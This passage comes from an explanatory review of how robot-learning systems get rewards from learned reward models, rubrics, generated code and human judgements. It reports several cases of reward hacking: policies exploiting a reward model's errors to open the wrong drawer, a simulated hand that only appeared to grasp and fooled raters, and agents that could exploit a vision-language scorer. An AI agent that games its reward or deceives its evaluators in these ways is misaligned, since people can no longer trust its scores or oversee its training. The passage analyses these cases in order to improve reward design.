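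### Putting the other objects back

The fix that worked changes the frames given to the reward model. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, then renders the frames again. Robometer scores the new frames as usual. If the instruction named the lower drawer and the robot opened only the upper one, the new frames show the upper drawer in its starting position, and the attempt gets a low reward.

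On the starting policy's drawer attempts, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the real robot, policies trained in simulation this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original Robometer score.

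Re-rendering the frames without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, failed. Of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts, 85 had nudged another drawer, and after training on this rule only 25 of 512 attempts succeeded.

This repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator and a program to tell which objects the instruction names. The repair could also hide side effects. If the robot knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the reset would stand the vase up again before the reward model evaluated the scene.

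### Training on bad behaviour

Another approach is to train reward models on more examples of failure. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that robotics researchers collect mostly successes and discard failures, so their reward models give rewards that are too high.

In one study, researchers tested three reward models on videos of real robots that people had scored. They checked whether each model ranked pairs of attempts at the same task in the same order as the human evaluator. The rankings matched for 72–77% of pairs when the task was picking up and placing objects, but for only 52–62% when it was using tools. Random guessing would match 50%. In one video from the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to put a lid on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high scores.

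The team then gave one of the models, a general vision-language model, examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On harder tasks, such as pouring and using tools, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also showed how the score should change during the failure. The team did not train a robot with the improved scores, and the drawer experiment showed that better average accuracy can leave a harmful error in place.

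One objection is that vision-language models have already been trained on plenty of internet footage of accidents. Tian and colleagues reply that such footage rarely shows robots, or which of their actions people would reject. Another objection is that cameras can't record force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the attempts well without that information. This is a good answer for spilled nuts, which are visible on video, but not for the simulated hand, which fooled people too. A third suggestion is to measure the reward model's uncertainty instead of collecting dangerous failures. But without failures to test on, it is very hard to estimate how often the model scores a failure as a success.

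The choice of negative examples also affects what a reward model learns. DeepMind's team swapped instructions at random when it trained the Playhouse reward model, and Robometer's training used a similar method. A random swap usually changes both the action and the object, which makes the mismatch easy to detect. If the swapped instruction is to pick up a cup, for example, the model only has to detect that nobody is picking one up. To learn which drawer to reward, the model needs examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene, which Luo and colleagues recommend adding.

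There is good evidence that negative examples help in general. Adding recordings of failed attempts to Robometer's training data raised its agreement with the correct ranking of attempts from 0.54 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Removing the artificial negative examples from the smaller RoboReward model's training data increased its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale.

RoboReward's language models also wrote near misses, which are harder than random swaps, but these did not solve the drawer problem. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, RoboReward 8B gave an average score of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one. The near misses may have included too few cases of the right action on the wrong object. None of these studies trains a reward model on many such cases and then checks whether the agent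 still learns to open the wrong drawer.

### Fresh feedback on the new policy

The standard remedy for these failures is to keep collecting human judgements as the agent changes. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of the current policy throughout training, although less often as training went on. They also fitted three reward models to different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random, even though such differences are a sensible guide to where the models lack data.

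*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how DeepMind's team tested fresh feedback on tower-building in the Playhouse. People first asked the cloned agent to build towers from particular objects or in particular places, which produced 55,000 episodes. The team trained a reward model on raters' marks for these episodes, then used it to train a new agent. People gave the new agent similar requests, which produced another 66,000 episodes. The team then trained a second reward model on both sets of marks and used it to train a second agent.

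Each round's agent did better than the last on a test suite made for this task, and the second agent scored higher than people did. Fresh feedback probably helped, since the first agent's episodes would have included stages of tower-building and mistakes that were rare in the cloned agent's. But the second reward model also had more than twice as much data. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to collect another 66,000 episodes from the original cloned agent and train on those instead.

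The two rounds took about 10,000 hours of play for a single kind of request, assuming the usual five-minute episodes and not counting the raters' time. The paper calls reward models like this one "local" because their scores are useful only for behaviour close to that of the current policy. An agent that keeps improving at many tasks would need new marks from raters for all of them.

Fresh feedback also works only if raters can recognise the new mistake. Most people would notice a robot opening the wrong drawer, and once the robot had trained on Robometer for a while, they would see the mistake often enough to mark it many times. New comparisons of the simulated hand would have repeated the old error until somebody changed the images shown to raters.

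A control experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that relatively few labels might be enough for the drawer task. They fitted a small success classifier to 384 attempts, labelled by the simulator instead of people. Policies at various stages of development, including some trained on learned rewards, produced 288 of the attempts. Using the classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures fell by 1.2. From the same starting policy, Robometer had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. The researchers did not test a classifier fitted only to the other 96 attempts, so it is unclear how much the examples from later policies contributed.

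## Training methods that combine human judgement with written rules

Many recent systems need both people and written rules to produce a reward. The simplest combination adds a human reward to a scripted one, as Nayak and colleagues did with their simulated vehicle. In other systems, people judge whatever is hard to define, and a formula, rubric or program turns their judgements into numbers.

### A human verdict and a step counter

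Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, trained a VLA model to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso with two robot arms. The team works at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which published the results in November 2025. After each attempt, people rate the result on several measures of quality, and the team combines the ratings into a single label, success or failure. A formula does the rest. If an attempt ends at step $T$, the reward at step $t$ is

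$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

The return is the undiscounted sum of these rewards. The arms receive 50 commands per second, and the example below counts each command as a step. The paper doesn't give the size of the penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$, so the example uses 10,000, the number of steps in the 200 seconds the robot has to fold a T-shirt.

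| Attempt | Label | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Folds the shirt in 100 seconds | Success | −5,000 |
| Folds the shirt in 150 seconds | Success | −7,500 |
| Drops the shirt on the floor after 20 seconds, which ends the attempt | Failure | −11,000 |

The penalty has to be large because the robot loses a point at every step. With a penalty of only 2,000, dropping the shirt would score −3,000, and the robot would score higher by failing quickly than by folding anything.

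These returns score whole attempts. To score individual movements, the team trains a second network to predict the remaining return from the camera images and the instruction. Suppose it predicts −5,000 and, one second later, −4,900. The robot has used 50 steps but is 100 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage of its actions is $-50 - 4{,}900 + 5{,}000 = 50$. If it had crumpled the shirt and the prediction had dropped to −5,200, the advantage would be −250. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative". The VLA model learns to imitate all of them, with the label as an extra input, and the team then runs the robot with the label set to "positive".

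Practice on the robots more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, and it once made espresso for 13 hours straight. On a simpler laundry task, two other learning algorithms did far worse with the same data, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gains.

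In one experiment, the robot often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down, so the team labelled a fold a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. The human labels were useful because nobody had to write code to find the collar. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, the robot learned this without human corrections, but the appendix lists several hundred correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the labels achieved by themselves.

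The method still needs a lot of human work. People provide demonstrations, label every attempt, reset the scene and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. For the espresso task alone, the team collected 414 attempts without corrections and 429 with them.

A developer can check the formula and the labels, and plot the predicted return alongside a video to see whether the return falls when the robot makes a mistake. The main remaining error is that two successful attempts of equal length get the same return, even if the robot jerked the cup about in one of them. Raters can fail a careless attempt but can't mark it slightly lower. The formula also favours the faster of two successes, even when the user isn't in a hurry.

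### A rubric applied by Gemini

Scripted checks provided most of the reward in *SIMA 2*'s main reinforcement learning stage. The team also tried a form of self-improvement that didn't require anyone to write a check for each task. The agent attempted a task, and a Gemini model scored the video from 0 to 100 using a written rubric, which covered whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the rubric until Gemini's scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of paired recordings. A score of 50 or more counted as success. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

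The team first tested this on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, the Viking game it had kept out of the agent's earlier training. The tasks included gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At first the agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

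However, the same Gemini reward model produced both the training signal and these results, so an agent that had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes could show the same rising scores. The team already had scripted checks for ASKA from its earlier tests, and results from those would have been more convincing.

A second experiment provides better evidence. Another Gemini model proposed the tasks, focusing on the agent's weak skills, such as using ASKA's crafting menu. Afterwards, people gave the agent step-by-step instructions for progressing through the game's sequence of technologies. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 agent and built a shelter within an hour. Building a shelter is a milestone in the game itself, so this result doesn't depend on Gemini's evaluation of a video.

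The team also used the method in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive scenes from text or images. After training in city scenes, the agent scored higher on most tasks in natural scenes it had not trained in, though Gemini again did the scoring.

The main attraction of this method is that it needs very little human input. Developers can read and edit the rubric, but that doesn't tell them how Gemini will apply it to a particular video. If the agent walks up to the wrong silo, Gemini may score the attempt almost as highly as one that reaches the right silo. The check that Luo and colleagues recommend before training could reveal this problem.

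### Human choices among machine-made rewards

In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) criticise the reward in $\pi^*_{0.6}$ for measuring only the time to success, not how well the robot moves. This is mostly fair, although Amin and colleagues' raters considered quality when deciding what counted as success.

Chen and colleagues wanted a score for every moment of an attempt without asking people to provide those scores. They recorded a humanoid robot doing tabletop tasks, such as passing a plate from one hand to the other. One expert watched 100 pairs of attempts side by side, from three camera angles, and chose the one in each pair that did the task better, with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contact.

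The team then gave GPT-5.5 frames from each recording and a written rubric that assigns scores to milestones and lists visible failures that force a frame's score to zero. The frames were in random order, so GPT-5.5 could not simply give later frames higher scores. It scored every recording 12 times, with some randomness. For each recording, the team kept one of the 12 sequences of scores, choosing them so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible. For example, if the expert preferred attempt A to attempt B, the team could keep a sequence that totals 900 for A and one that totals 800 for B, even if B's totals were usually higher. A smaller vision-language model learned to reproduce the selected scores and became the reward model for all the tasks.

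The expert's choices constrain this reward less than it may seem. Suppose GPT-5.5's totals were random numbers, and each attempt appeared in only one pair. The team could then fail to match a choice only if all 12 totals for A were lower than all 12 for B. The probability of that is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{24}{12}} = \frac{1}{2{,}704{,}156}.$$

Even meaningless scores would therefore agree with nearly all 100 choices after selection. GPT-5.5's scores were surely better than random, but most of the information in the reward probably came from GPT-5.5 and the rubric, and little from the expert. The paper does not include a comparison with a reward model trained on unselected scores, so it does not show how much the expert added.

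During practice, the team compared each short stretch of movement with stretches from other attempts that began in similar-looking situations. Those in the top 30% got a "positive" label, which the policy used much as in $\pi^*_{0.6}$. The robot practised each task 100 times per round.

| Task | After copying demonstrations | After two rounds of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Packing an object in a box | 93% | 100% |
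| Inserting a bottle into a cup carrier | 70% | 98% |
| Passing a plate between hands | 53% | 96% |

On the plate task, a simpler version that copied only the best whole attempts reached about 84%. The full method did better, probably because it could also learn from good movements within failed attempts.

The robot also did things that were not in the demonstrations. It nudged a box into a better position before grasping it, and it tried again after failing to insert a bottle.

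In this method, people supply the demonstrations, the 100 comparisons and the rubric, and they run the robot. A developer can read the rubric and the short description that GPT-5.5 wrote for each frame, but the final reward model outputs only numbers. The published results count successes and failures, so they don't show whether the robot's movements became smoother or safer, which was the reason for asking the expert. The reward model also stays fixed while the policy changes, and two rounds may be too few to show whether the robot would eventually find behaviour that the model scores too highly.

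### Preferences turned into code

*ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, uses language models to write rewards from requests that people make in their own words. A person watches a simulated robot arm and types, for example, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." GPT-4o interprets the request using earlier requests and what the robot just did, then plans the reward in stages. o1-mini writes the code, which for this request subtracts 0.5 from the reward at every step where the speed is above 0.02. The robot trains on several versions of the reward, and the person picks the behaviour they like best and can then ask for another change.

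Generated reward code is unusually easy to inspect, because anyone who reads code can see which number defines "too fast" and change it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, consider this the main advantage of generated code. They note that its main limitation is that it needs facts such as the positions of objects, which are often unavailable outside a simulator.

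The researchers tested ROSETTA on 116 preferences, in sequences of two to four. The trained policies succeeded 87% of the time on average. For 86% of the preferences, the person was more satisfied with the new behaviour than with the old. This figure appears in the abstract as "86% human satisfaction", but it measures how often satisfaction improved. The average satisfaction score was 79%. People liked ROSETTA's results better than those of two earlier reward-writing systems, except when they were only correcting how the robot did the same task.

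The 87% figure needs careful interpretation because the generated code also defines success. If the language models misinterpret a request, the robot can pass the wrong test every time. Srivastava and colleagues found that this often happened when requests were phrased unusually. The models mostly ignored the request and returned a slightly edited version of the old reward, which the robot could already satisfy.

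One person wanted the robot to push a ball across the table to a spot beside a bin. Some of the trained policies picked the ball up and placed it there, which passed the code's test. The person preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently but never got it to the target, even though its success rate was zero. This person cared more about pushing than about where the ball ended up, but hadn't made that clear in the request. The code rewarded the robot for keeping its gripper closed, but the bonus for success outweighed that reward.

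People therefore have to supply a request, watch the results and choose between them. Their choice is essential because it can catch errors that the success rate doesn't show. Across all the preferences, people chose the behaviour with the highest success rate only 66% of the time.

Some of the policies also controlled a real robot that rearranged coloured cubes. They succeeded 72.5% of the time after one preference and 80.0% after a second. A separate vision system tracked each cube's position.

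### The case for rewarding consequences

Researchers disagree about which kind of signal should take priority. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for rewards based on the consequences of an agent's actions. When a person rates an action before its effects are known, a better method that looks wrong to the rater gets a low reward, so the agent can learn only what the rater already recognises as good.

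Their position allows for human feedback. If someone eats a cake and reports that it tastes good, that report is a consequence, whereas an expert's opinion of the recipe is a prejudgement. By this standard, the labels in $\pi^*_{0.6}$ are fairly well grounded, because people judge the folded shirt rather than the movements that produced it. The Playhouse marks are closer to prejudgement, because raters marked each apparent step forwards or backwards. *SIMA 2* cites the essay when it describes agents that learn by acting, yet its self-improvement depends on a model's assessment of a video.

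The main difficulty is deciding which consequences to count. The can-pushing robot's reward depended on a real consequence, the can's final position, but not on spills or scratches. Adding the missing consequences one by one brings back the problems of scripting a reward.

Silver and Sutton propose letting users adjust the reward. A neural network would combine many measured signals, and feedback on users' satisfaction would change the combination over time, so that a little human input could direct a lot of independent learning. The proposal is reasonable, but the network would itself be a reward model fitted to human feedback, so an agent could exploit its errors, as the drawer-opening robot exploited Robometer's.

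Human feedback may also limit an agent's performance less than the argument suggests. The humanoid in *CLIFT* learned to retry a failed insertion even though its reward came partly from a person's preferences. People can often recognise a good method that they didn't demonstrate, so the limit matters most for tasks where they can't.

### The case for learning rewards from people

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues that people's intentions are hard to write down, but that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce one. It therefore proposes that an agent learn what to do from a reward model trained on people's feedback, and how to do it through reinforcement learning. In the ROSETTA experiment, for example, a person wanted a ball pushed, and neither the request nor the code captured the intention, but the person knew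 which video was closest to it.

This approach fails when people can't judge the result, as with the simulated hand that only appeared to hold an object. Errors in the reward model are another problem. According to Stanford lecture slides on reinforcement learning for robots, general-purpose reward models "could work, but RL will exploit weaknesses if they exist".

Leike and colleagues expected this problem and proposed two main remedies: to keep collecting feedback while the agent trains, and to train further agents that help people evaluate. A person judging a computer chip design, for example, could use assistants that measure its speed, estimate how hot it will get and look for security flaws. For a robot, a much simpler aid may be enough, such as the extra camera angles in *CLIFT*. But assistants also need rewards, so the second remedy works only if their tasks are easier to judge than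 the original one.

### The case for practice in simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder focuses more on where robots will get enough practice. Vedder expects robot learning to follow the path of language models, which developers first trained to imitate text and then improved with large-scale reinforcement learning. In that second stage, models learned to notice and correct their own mistakes by being scored on their final answers. Robots are still mostly at the imitation stage, with people stepping in to correct them, and Vedder considers it untenable to do that for every new task. The hundreds of corrected espresso attempts in $\pi^*_{0.6}$ support this view. Vedder proposes recreating real situations in a conventional simulator, training there on a large scale and transferring the policy back to the real robot.

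One objection is that simulators are not realistic enough. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Lee (2026) reports that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and the real robot could then walk without any changes, but that this approach works less well for many other tasks. The Stanford slides call simulation technology "still very primitive" in discussing humanoids.

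A more basic objection is that a simulator still needs a reward. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, summarises an MIT team's argument that the main obstacle to wider use of reinforcement learning in robotics is designing the training environment by hand, including its rewards. This weakens the comparison with language models, because a computer can usually check the answer to a maths problem, but a simulated kitchen has no built-in test of whether someone has tidied it well.

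Both objections have partial replies. On realism, the Stanford slides note that simulators can already model soft objects, though slowly, and recommend betting on more computing power. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) suggests a compromise when a policy doesn't transfer directly. Its method learns in simulation how promising different situations are, then uses those estimates to guide practice on the real robot. This helped on five tasks that required dexterity. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) supports the same reality-to-simulation-to-reality approach as Vedder, but the company has a commercial interest in the idea because it bought a robot simulation business in July 2026.

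The MIT team proposes automating reward design. ROSETTA already does part of this by writing the reward code, and its cube policies worked on a real robot. However, cubes are much easier to simulate than laundry, and people still had to choose between the trained policies. Better simulation would not remove the need for that choice, because the effects of a bad reward can persist when a policy is used in the real world, as they did with the drawer-opening robot.
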